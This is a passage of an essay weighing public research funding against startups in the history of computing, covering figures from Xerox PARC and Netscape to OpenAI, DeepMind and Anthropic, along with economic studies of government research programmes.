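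Fong's evidence is good because he names the people who carried the ideas. About fifteen Xerox researchers went to Apple. Charles Simonyi, who had helped write the Alto's word processor, moved to Microsoft and led the development of Word. Fong overstates the government's role when he also credits it with a 1945 essay by Vannevar Bush, who imagined a desk that could store and link documents. Bush was a presidential science adviser, but he published the idea in a magazine and no agency built the desk.

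Fong mostly discusses how people use computers, and other parts of the computer have a different history. Intel developed the microprocessor, which put a computer's central functions on one chip, for a Japanese calculator company and without military research money. Price also mattered, since each Alto cost more than $16,000 to build, while Apple sold the Macintosh for about $2,500 in 1984. Public money paid for many of the ideas and for training many of the people, a large company built the prototype, and young firms made a product that ordinary customers would buy.

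### Mosaic and Netscape

The web browser went from public laboratory to startup much faster. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a physics laboratory funded by European governments, and at first few people outside research used it. In 1993 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that was easy to install and could show pictures alongside text. Marc Andreessen, then a student, and Eric Bina, a staff programmer, wrote the first version. The centre, which relied heavily on National Science Foundation funding, made Mosaic free for non-commercial use.

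Andreessen moved to California, where he met Jim Clark, the founder of the computer maker Silicon Graphics. Fong lists Clark among the entrepreneurs who had trained in ARPA-funded groups, in his case at the University of Utah. In 1994 Andreessen and Clark founded Mosaic Communications with Clark's money, hired several of the original programmers and wrote a new browser from scratch. The University of Illinois objected to the name and claimed that the company was using its property. The company renamed itself Netscape, settled, and went public in August 1995, sixteen months after its founding.

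Andreessen co-wrote the *Little Tech Agenda*, which includes a line about greatness starting in a garage. But his own greatest success began at a federally funded university centre and continued at Netscape, a company with a wealthy co-founder, so the line describes Netscape's origins poorly. Netscape better supports the claim that startups drive progress. It hired a full team, improved its browser quickly and developed the encryption that let people send card numbers to online shops. A university centre had neither the staff nor much reason to do all that.

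Mosaic also reached the market without Netscape. The university licensed it through a small firm, Spyglass, and Microsoft used the code in its first Internet Explorer. Even without Andreessen, someone would probably have written a popular browser. It would probably still have come from a university or laboratory, because students and laboratory staff had written most of the early rivals too.

### What new firms and venture capital added

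Fairchild is the best example of the startup story. Eight people left William Shockley's semiconductor laboratory to found it in 1957, and they had a product on the market within ten months, according to *Makers of the microchip* (2010). Robert Noyce, one of the eight, recalled in ETHW's *Oral-History* that they chose silicon transistors because there was already a market, "primarily a military market at that time". Their colleague Jean Hoerni then devised the planar process, which turned transistor making from a handcraft into high-volume production, as Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* explains.

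When McNamara's cuts made military sales less dependable, Fairchild set out to create civilian demand. In the mid-1960s it sold copies of a rival's chips at half the rival's price, betting that its costs would fall and the market would grow. Bugos adds that the company wrote notes showing hesitant manufacturers how to build consumer products around its chips. No agency had a reason to do this, and the largest private customer had already declined.

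Flamm offers an economic reason why new firms are so often the first to sell a new product. The product takes sales away from a company's older ones, so an incumbent gains less from it than a newcomer with no existing sales to lose. Fairchild soon had this problem. It was slow to sell integrated circuits, and several of its engineers left to make them elsewhere, including at Signetics, the rival whose designs Fairchild copied. Flamm's argument does not depend on startups beginning in garages or without government involvement, and it could apply to AI as well.

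Government rules sometimes slowed things down. Intel released its 8086 processor in June 1978, but the version that met military standards came out two years later, when civilian customers were already buying the 8086's successor.

Venture capital helped people leave large companies and try something new. Banks want security for a loan, while venture investors buy shares in firms that may have no product yet and expect many of them to fail. The practice took time to develop. Fairchild's founders got most of their money from an established firm, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, after many others had refused. Venture investment grew much larger after the late 1970s, when the US government cut the tax on capital gains and made it easier for pension funds to invest in risky companies. The startup story is right that lighter rules helped here, but those rules governed investment, not the safety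 of what the companies made.

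## Does public research money lead to private innovation?

Public money appears at nearly every stage in the history of computing, from ARPA's grants to the government's early chip orders. It may not have caused the private successes that followed, because companies might have paid for the same work themselves, or someone else might have done it a few years later. The best-known dispute about this is over the iPhone.

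### Who made the iPhone possible?

*The Entrepreneurial State* (Mazzucato, 2011), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, challenged the British government's view that it need only provide good conditions for business. Economists usually justify public research as a response to market failure, such as a company's inability to stop rivals from using its discoveries. Mazzucato thinks governments do much more than fill such gaps. In her account, they see a new field's potential before business does, fund the riskiest stage and sometimes oversee commercialisation. She concludes that the revolutions in computers, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology would not "have occurred without the leading role of the state".

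Mazzucato's favourite example is the iPhone. In *What the Steve Jobs Movie Won't Tell You About Apple's Success*, she told Parramore that "everything you can do with an iPhone was government-funded", and listed the internet, GPS, the touchscreen and the voice assistant Siri. She calls Jobs a genius, but objects that taxpayers carry the risk while companies keep the reward. The US Department of Energy backed a $465 million loan to Tesla, which succeeded, and lent about as much to the solar company Solyndra, which failed. A venture capitalist would have used part of the gain from Tesla to cover the loss on Solyndra. Mazzucato wants governments to be able to do the same by keeping shares in the companies or in their patents.

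Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, accepts that many of these technologies had some connection to public money, but denies that governments meant to produce them. Wayne Westerman, who co-founded the touchscreen company FingerWorks, had received a National Science Foundation scholarship as a doctoral student. But about 2,000 other students received one every year, and the foundation was not trying to produce touchscreens when it funded him. Mingardi adds that public spending in Western democracies grew from about 10 per cent of national income to more than 40 per cent during the twentieth century, so it would be strange if none of it had reached an important inventor.

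The economist Deirdre McCloskey and Mingardi later wrote a book-length reply, and summarised it in an article for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), which favours free markets. They point out that the city of Mountain View built the road outside Google's office, and nobody thinks the city caused the search engine. Paying for an ingredient is different from causing the product, because the maker might have found the ingredient elsewhere. In a passage from the book, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), they accuse Mazzucato of giving the state credit "without considering private substitutes as counterfactuals".

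The logic is right, but the road is a poor comparison because any developer could have paved one, whereas it is hard to name a company that would have launched GPS satellites in the 1970s. Mazzucato makes a similar point in the IMF's *Taking on the critics* (2020), noting that the United States spent billions on GPS long before anyone built a taxi app on it. McCloskey and Mingardi also do what they accuse her of, calling the scholarship a "mildly helpful" condition and a free society a "powerfully sufficient" one without measuring either.

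The British innovation foundation Nesta accepts that the phone's parts have public origins but objects that Mazzucato leaves out most of the work of making them useful. For example, publicly funded scientists discovered giant magnetoresistance, which lets hard drives read very small magnetic marks, but IBM's work applying it to hard drives may have mattered as much.

### The problem of the missing comparison

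Both sides need to know what would have happened without the money, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe this for a single invention. One guess, in Nintil's blog post *Thoughts on Mariana Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, is that the internet would have arrived later without ARPA. If so, Mazzucato's strongest claim, which requires ARPA to have been necessary, is false, but ARPA may still have been a very good use of money.

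Researchers can do better by studying hundreds of grants or contracts, but comparing recipients with non-recipients is still misleading. Agencies prefer strong universities and promising companies, which would probably have done well anyway. Public money can also replace private money that a company would have spent on the same project, which economists call crowding out. When public money attracts private money, they call it crowding in.

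Fleming, Greene and colleagues (Science, 2019) examined every US patent issued to American inventors since 1926 to measure how many relied on federal research. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged federal support, or if it cited a patent or scientific paper that did. By this measure, 28.2 per cent of the patents issued in 2017 relied on federal research. Between 1976 and 2016, the share was 34.6 per cent for patents from startups with venture capital, compared with 21.7 per cent for corporate patents as a whole.

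Fleming and colleagues also found that patents that relied on federal research received more citations from later patents, even compared with similar patents that did not rely on it. But inventors may cite papers they did not need, and Fleming and colleagues say they did not estimate what inventors would have done without any government funding.

To estimate that, economists look for occasions when money arrived for reasons that had little to do with the recipients' prospects.

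### War and defence

During the Second World War, the US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development under Vannevar Bush. The office signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, for radar, penicillin, rockets and much else. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the contracts from archives and matched them to patents. They treated each technology in each county as a cluster, measured how much of its patenting in the 1940s the office had paid for, and compared patenting before and after the war.

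Before the war, the clusters that would get a lot of money and those that would get none grew at similar rates. By 1970, the most heavily funded ones were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than the unfunded ones. The most extreme case was Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory. By 1960, its inventors were filing ten times as many electronics patents as before the war.

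Neither the original contractors nor later government grants to the same places accounted for the growth. Gross and Sampat think the contracts started growth that could sustain itself, as companies and inventors moved in and new firms appeared. Some counties could have gained at the expense of others, so the researchers also compared countries. They found that patenting in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50 per cent more in the United States than in Britain and France.

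This is the best evidence for the state-led story, but Gross and Sampat are careful about applying it today. Before the war, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture, so the wartime contracts may have had a larger effect than similar contracts would now. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* also notes that politicians who want to repeat the wartime effort usually invoke the Manhattan Project and forget the office that ran the wider programme.

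In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested whether publicly funded research displaces private research, using data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on individual French companies. They relied on predicted changes in defence research because governments may favour industries that are already doing well, and defence research depends more on wars and politics than on an industry's commercial prospects. In a 2019 draft, they estimated that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research there.

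For example, in an industry where the government spends $100 million a year on research and companies spend $300 million, another $10 million from the government would lead companies to add $15 million to $18 million. The extra private research also raised productivity, and companies in the same industry in other countries increased their research too. On average, then, defence research increases private research, but this average covers many industries and is a poor guide to the effect of any one project.

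### The race to the Moon

The Apollo programme fits the popular picture of a great national project better than the wartime contracts do. The government set a single goal with a deadline, and in the mid-1960s NASA received over 0.7 per cent of national income. At the peak, NASA and its contractors employed more than 400,000 people.

NASA hired companies that were already good at the work, so their later success is weak evidence that the funding helped them. Kantor and Whalley address this problem in a 2023 draft of *Moonshot*. They identified the technologies a space programme needed from the CIA's declassified reports on Soviet space technology, then used American patents from before 1958 to find the counties and industries that already specialised in those technologies. Manufacturing in these places had grown much as it did elsewhere until Sputnik brought them a windfall. The data covered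 large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

Manufacturing output, employment and investment rose in the places that did the space work. However, the published version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) concludes that the programme "had only modest economic effects". Each dollar of federal spending added about 30 cents to local output, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The 2023 draft put the figure at about $1.60, so the exact number is unreliable. In both versions, though, space research raised output no more than ordinary government spending did.

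The gains were also narrowly local. Kantor and Whalley could not detect productivity gains in neighbouring firms, which they should have seen if NASA's contractors had made discoveries that others could use. They also found that inventors moved to places with space contracts, so those places might have gained at the expense of others. But when they accounted for migration and trade, the national effect was about the same as the local one. Apollo therefore seems to have raised national output somewhat, but without a wider rise in productivity.

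They acknowledge gaps in their method. They did not count NASA's spending at universities or its own centres, or any benefits outside manufacturing. If Apollo's orders helped to make chips cheaper for everyone, a comparison between counties would probably not show that effect.

The study of the war contracts measured mostly patents and the study of the Moon programme measured mostly factory output, so comparing them doesn't show that the contracts worked and the Moon programme did not. If there is a real difference, one possible reason is that radar and electronics found many civilian buyers after 1945, while there was little civilian demand for lunar landers.

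### Small grants to new companies

Since 1982 the US Small Business Innovation Research programme has required federal agencies with large research budgets to reserve a small share for small businesses. Mingardi dismissed the programme as "forcing some public bodies to sign checks" and complained that Mazzucato had not named a single technology that succeeded because of it.

In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied the programme at the Department of Energy, where officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cut-off. A company just above the line is much like one just below it, as the National Academies explain, so comparing how they do afterwards shows the effect of the grant. In her 2014 draft, Howell found that a first grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, with more than two-thirds of the effect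 coming within two years. Winners also had at least 30 per cent more patents, weighted by citations, as well as higher revenue and better odds of survival. Howell thinks the money mattered more than the prestige of winning, and it helped most where companies had trouble raising funds.

Winners of a first grant could then apply for a larger one. In the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that this second grant had no measurable effect beyond a slight rise in patents. Nearly 40 per cent of the first-grant winners did not apply for it, perhaps because some had already found private investors. The second grant's weak results are a problem for Mazzucato's recommendation that the British version of the programme give bigger sums to fewer companies.

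Howell studied energy startups and cannot say whether the programme increased venture funding for energy overall. But the result suggests that public money helps a young company most when private money is hard to get. Frontier AI developers raise billions from investors, while a small group that tests other companies' models for safety may find private money much harder to get.

### A layer between state and market

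In *Why leading on AI innovation means thinking beyond 'market freedom'*, a 2026 World Economic Forum article, Eesley argues that both sides miss the decisive factor, which is the institutions that turn research into industries, such as university licensing offices, applied research institutes and networks of experienced founders. He credits Silicon Valley's growth to people like Frederick Terman, who planned the Stanford Industrial Park next to the university's laboratories in 1951, and to the licensing office that Stanford opened in 1970. Taiwan's government-backed research institute ITRI played a similar role when it created the chipmaker TSMC in 1987. Eesley thinks that without such institutions, the same public money "would have produced papers".

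Some of the evidence above supports Eesley. Gross and Sampat also credit the wartime success to how the programme joined researchers, manufacturers and soldiers, not to any single institution. But Eesley's own cases are all successes, so the counterfactual problem applies here too. Boston fell behind Silicon Valley even though it had MIT, which Eesley praises for the same kind of institutions. He is also a Stanford professor who gives much of the credit to Stanford. He reports that a National Science Foundation programme attracted more than $1 billion in matching commitments for $135 million of its own, but doesn't ask how much the partners would have spent anyway.

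His remarks on AI are more useful. He lists evaluation, safety research, the auditing of frontier models and access to computing power as areas that don't yet have settled institutions. A company has little reason to pay for an auditor who might delay its product, and a government won't create auditors by funding only model-building.

### Why good returns do not prove good choices

The stronger studies support public funding for applied research that many organisations carry out and others can build on, and for small early grants to companies that struggle to raise money. The grants showed results within about two years. The wartime clusters' lead was still growing after twenty-five years, so a government would have learned little by judging such a programme at the next election. Apollo shows that a programme with a huge budget and a clear goal can achieve that goal without doing much for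 the rest of the economy.

These studies do not show that governments are good at choosing which technology to back, because the economists deliberately removed the government's judgement from their comparisons. Kantor and Whalley used the CIA's reports so that NASA's choice of contractors would not distort the result, and Moretti and colleagues used defence budgets for a similar reason. Howell's method would have worked equally well if officials had ranked the companies by drawing lots. The studies estimate the effects of funding, but do not compare the projects that officials chose with the best ones they turned down.

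The studies also measure average effects, mostly on patents, jobs and output, while the state-led story is about rare breakthroughs. A programme can raise these averages and still fund the wrong approach to the most important problem, as ARPA arguably did with symbolic AI.

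## Who paid for and built today's AI systems?

The laboratories ARPA favoured mostly neglected neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. These programs learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and deep learning means training networks with many layers. Until 2012, public agencies, charities and one telephone company paid for most of the important research on them, usually in small amounts. Since then, most of the money has come from Google, Microsoft and a few other large companies, which employed the researchers or financed the startups that did.

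Most of the steps below had several sponsors, and the table gives the main ones.

| Step | People | Employer | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation becomes popular, 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton, Ronald Williams | University of California San Diego, Carnegie Mellon | US Navy, System Development Foundation |
| Networks that read handwriting, from 1988 | Yann LeCun and colleagues | Bell Laboratories | AT&T |
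| Neural network revival, from 2004 | Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio | Universities in Toronto, New York and Montreal | CIFAR, public research grants |
| Programmable graphics chips, 2007 | Ian Buck and colleagues | Stanford, then Nvidia | DARPA, then Nvidia |
| ImageNet, 2009 | Fei-Fei Li and colleagues | Princeton, then Stanford | National Science Foundation, Google, Microsoft |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever, Hinton | University of Toronto | Canadian public grants |
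| AlphaGo, 2016 | David Silver, Demis Hassabis and colleagues | DeepMind | Google |
| The transformer, 2017 | Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues | Google | Google |
| GPT-1 and GPT-2, 2018–2019 | Alec Radford, Sutskever and colleagues | OpenAI | Private donors |
| GPT-3 to ChatGPT, 2020–2022 | OpenAI staff | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Claude, from 2023 | Dario Amodei and colleagues | Anthropic | Wealthy individuals, then Google and Amazon |
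| Gemini, from 2023 | Google DeepMind staff | Google | Google |

### A telephone company and a Canadian charity

Backpropagation trains a neural network by tracing its errors back through its layers and slightly adjusting every connection to reduce them. The researchers who popularised it in 1986 had support from the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a charity funded by the sale of a defence software company. Neural networks were a minority interest in AI at the time. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, were AI specialists, and Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that all four preferred the rival symbolic approach.

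Hinton was then at Carnegie Mellon, one of the universities ARPA had built up. He moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to take military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that depends heavily on government grants, gave him a post with time for research. In 2004 it began funding a small programme that brought together Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and others who still believed in neural networks. CIFAR chose people, asked little of them and made them meet, much as Licklider's office had done, but on a far smaller budget.

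LeCun had spent the years in between at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. He and his colleagues built networks that read handwritten digits, first on envelopes and then on cheques, and by the late 1990s banks were using the system on perhaps a tenth of American cheques. By then AT&T had split itself up and the group had dispersed. The episode fits neither founding story well, because an incumbent paid for one of the field's best ideas, turned it into a product and then lost interest.

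### Three million pictures and two graphics cards

Fei-Fei Li, then an assistant professor at Princeton, thought programs were bad at recognising objects because researchers showed them too few pictures. She and her colleagues collected more than 3 million labelled photographs in about 5,000 categories, according to NSF's *Image recognition*. Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* presents her as a junior researcher with few resources who found a backer in Kai Li, a senior computer scientist.

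The NSF gave Fei-Fei Li half a million dollars in 2009, "when no one else would", according to Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) of a history of DeepMind. The grant was an excellent investment, but "no one else" is an overstatement, because Li and her colleagues also acknowledged grants from Google and Microsoft in the 2009 paper that introduced the ImageNet database.

The computing power came from chips made for video games. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, draw images by doing many simple calculations at once, and training a neural network needs the same kind of arithmetic. Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford, found ways to use GPUs for general calculation, partly on a DARPA grant. The chipmaker Nvidia hired him and in 2007 released CUDA, software that let other programmers do the same. Nvidia kept paying for CUDA for years although few customers wanted it, so people who bought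 graphics cards to play games were in effect financing deep learning.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. It won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. This is the closest AI comes to a garage legend, but Krizhevsky was Hinton's doctoral student at a public university. He worked with Hinton and another student, Ilya Sutskever, on data that the NSF had helped pay for, using a type of network that LeCun had developed at Bell Laboratories.

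### Google buys the researchers

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever then formed a company, DNNresearch, to raise the price of hiring them. It had no products and no plan to make any. In December 2012, Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid for it by email while Hinton ran the auction from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Google bought the company for $44 million, in effect hiring a professor and two of his students.

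DeepMind, the smallest bidder, was two years old. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in London to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Hassabis and Legg had met at a University College London research unit that the Gatsby charity funds. Their early backers included Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's American venture firm. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million.

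Digitopoly says it is "difficult to imagine an alternative path" and blames London's shortage of patient investors. It adds that Britain's public funder, UK Research and Innovation, gave Hassabis nothing. That agency was created only in 2018, so the criticism should be aimed at its predecessors.

Google's money let DeepMind do research that earned very little for years, including AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But DeepMind's founders lost their independence in the sale to Google. They worried about one company controlling AGI and spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

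In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a design that lets a network compare every word in a passage with every other word at the same time. Earlier designs processed words in order. The change suited GPUs and made it practical to train on far more text. Google used transformers to improve its search engine, but OpenAI was the first to sell a hugely popular chatbot built on one. Flamm's explanation of why newcomers so often sell a new product first fits this case well, since a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce Google's income from search advertisements. All eight researchers later left Google, mostly for startups, and in 2024 Google paid heavily to get one of them back.

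### A Manhattan Project without a government

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The exchange is in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection on the forum LessWrong drawn from court records and OpenAI's blog posts.

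Altman combined both founding stories in a short email. He borrowed the name of a state project, the Manhattan Project, but gave the government no part in his own. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation". He also wrote that they would "aggressively support all regulation".

In June Altman proposed that five people should decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way. The delay may have been sensible, since people with a laboratory would get more attention, but it gave the laboratory priority over regulation. By November the plan included a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology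 that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI was short of money from the start. Musk thought $100 million was too little to announce, and told Altman's co-founder Greg Brockman to say $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever others did not give. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million. The total was roughly a seventh of the $1 billion OpenAI had announced. In 2022 Musk told Altman that he had provided almost all of the early funding, but by these figures he provided about a third.

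Talent was expensive too. In February 2016 Brockman reported that Google paid the researcher Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, and that Facebook had verbally offered someone else about $1.25 million. OpenAI's founding staff got $275,000 and some Y Combinator stock. Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that most early staff sincerely believed in the mission, and their willingness to take less money supports this.

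OpenAI's founders were less committed to openness than the name implied. In January 2016, less than a month after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the others that "it's totally OK to not share the science" as AI got closer, although sharing would help with recruitment for now. Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI also depended on the companies it hoped to counterbalance. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that Amazon was OpenAI's first cloud supplier, offering $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft won the business in 2016 with a similar discount. The next year OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a program to play the video game Dota 2, but Microsoft refused because it would have lost too much money on the deal. OpenAI instead rented computers from Google, the company Altman had proposed beating to AI two years earlier.

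### From donations to Microsoft

Sutskever explained the problem in a July 2017 email. Until recently, he wrote, nobody had known how to make many GPUs work together on one experiment, so a university could compete with Google. That was no longer true. He estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's 15,000 to 20,000. Building AGI would take large amounts of capital, and donors were unlikely to supply it.

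The founders agreed they might need a company that could take investors, but they disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted to start with majority ownership and control. In September, Brockman and Sutskever told him this could give him absolute control over AGI, although they had founded OpenAI to avoid an AI "dictatorship". Musk answered that he was a fool to be providing "free funding for you to create a startup", and stopped funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

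In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Elon Musk that DeepMind had spent around $250 million in 2016, not counting its computers. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it as a "cash cow". Musk liked the idea, but OpenAI did not take it up, and Musk left its board in February. That December he wrote that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

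In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company controlled by its nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, thought the cap was too high to be much of a constraint. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Kevin Scott, its technology chief, had become "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training models. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. In a 2020 email published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars".

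Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85 per cent of investors' contributions to OpenAI, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. It invested up to $2 billion more in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI manager, testified that Altman had told staff in 2022 that they needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft's money coming. According to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had worried that OpenAI would overtake Microsoft as Microsoft had once overtaken IBM.

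In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board existed so that people without a financial interest could overrule the business. Within a day or so Microsoft had prepared a subsidiary that could hire Altman and his staff, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Altman returned within five days. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott had discussed the new board's membership with him by text message and objected to some candidates, although Microsoft had no seat on the board.

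People often propose independent boards as a safety check on AI developers. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove the chief executive but could not stop staff and computing power from going elsewhere.

### What Musk v. OpenAI settled

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, claiming they had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. He wanted Altman off the board and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk had sued because he could not have control.

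Both sides could find support in the emails. In November 2015, before the launch, Musk had suggested an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit", which is close to what OpenAI became. But in 2017 he also told the others to either leave or continue as a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". When Scott learned of OpenAI's commercial plans in 2018, he wondered whether its big donors knew. The filings GeekWire read are a partial record, which Musk's lawyers chose to support his case.

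The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not decide whether anyone had misused a charity, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

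So the verdict does not show that either account of OpenAI's origins is right. The testimony did show how much the company had changed since its founding. By then, investors valued it at $852 billion, and Brockman put his own stake at about $30 billion.

### Anthropic's money

In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic. They wanted the new company to put more emphasis on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about AI, led its first funding round, of $124 million. Anthropic raised another $580 million in 2022, mostly from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. FTX collapsed that November, and its bankruptcy administrators later sold its Anthropic shares.

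Google invested in Anthropic in early 2023. Amazon promised up to $4 billion later that year and another $4 billion in 2024, and Anthropic trains its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon. Microsoft and Nvidia joined the investors in November 2025. Anthropic secured a promise of more than $1 billion from an established company less than three years after its launch, whereas OpenAI took almost four years to get its first $1 billion from one.

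Anthropic's founders tried to keep investors from taking control by letting a trust, whose members own no shares, appoint a majority of the board. This arrangement hasn't been through a crisis like OpenAI's, and because Anthropic rents computers from some of its shareholders, it would have trouble defying them for long.

### How the lab histories explain success

Books on this story give different reasons for the laboratories' success. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) credits a small group of stubborn researchers and the companies that competed to hire them, and recounts the Lake Tahoe auction. Metz interviewed hundreds of people over about eight years, but finished before ChatGPT was released. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is about Hassabis, his scientific ambition and the friends he recruited. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, describes his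 gift for persuading people and raising money.

In *Supremacy* (2024), Parmy Olson focuses more on the buyers. She argues that Hassabis and Altman both set out to build AI for everyone's benefit, but each ended up strengthening a giant company because only giants could pay. The emails support her argument. Karen Hao goes further in *Empire of AI* (2025). As Big Think describes it, she likens OpenAI to a colonial empire that extracts resources and exploits labour. She also reports on the poorly paid workers who label data and on communities near data centres. Without those workers, neither ImageNet nor ChatGPT would have existed in the form it did.

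The three writers had very different access to their subjects. Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council's *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. OpenAI cooperated with Hagey. Hao spent three days inside OpenAI in August 2019, as she recalled in PBS's *New book 'Empire of AI' investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*, but she told Mashable that the company later promised to help with her book and never did. She relied on interviews with more than 260 people.

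Authors with less access to founders are not necessarily more trustworthy. Hassabis's own account of his motives is valuable evidence, and former employees have grievances. But spending time with a founder tempts a writer to explain events by the founder's character. The review in Digitopoly faults Mallaby for leaving out the NSF, and says he shows in much more detail what Hassabis got from Google than what Google got from Hassabis.

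Biographies are also biased towards the startup story. They follow a gifted person to success, so grant officers, chip designers and cloud managers appear only when that person meets them. Olson and Hao correct this best, though both concentrate on how companies used their power and say less about who kept neural network research going before 2012.

### Did all the leading products come from startups?

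In March 2025 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sent the White House its advice on a national AI plan. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wrote in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* that every recent cutting-edge AI product had come "from startups, not Big Tech incumbents". The firm has a stake in this claim because it has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral.

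As written, the claim is false. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper had already won a Nobel Prize for their work on Google's AlphaFold, and Google's sister company Waymo was running driverless taxis. Eleven days after the firm published its advice, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which immediately took first place on LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes.

Startups were first to sell many of the products that changed how people use AI, including ChatGPT. Midjourney built a leading image generator without outside investors, though it rented Google's chips. Microsoft's head of AI research visited OpenAI in about 2017 and saw no immediate breakthrough, and Google had the transformer for five years before ChatGPT came out. If only established companies had been trying, chatbots would probably have arrived later.

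The phrase "not Big Tech incumbents" is misleading because OpenAI and Anthropic, though young companies, got much of what they needed from incumbents. Google trained or employed several of their leading researchers and invented the transformer. Nvidia, founded in 1993, made most of the chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google provided the data centres and much of the funding. By late 2025 Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and OpenAI had promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. A startup in this position competes with some incumbents on behalf of others. A hedge fund backed DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose success the firm cites as a warning.

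Universities now build few notable AI models. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, found that companies made about 60 per cent of notable new models in 2023, nearly 90 per cent in 2024 and more than 90 per cent in 2025. These figures do not separate startups from incumbents, so they cannot settle the dispute between them. The shift to companies has made the models harder to check, because few people outside the companies can build anything comparable.

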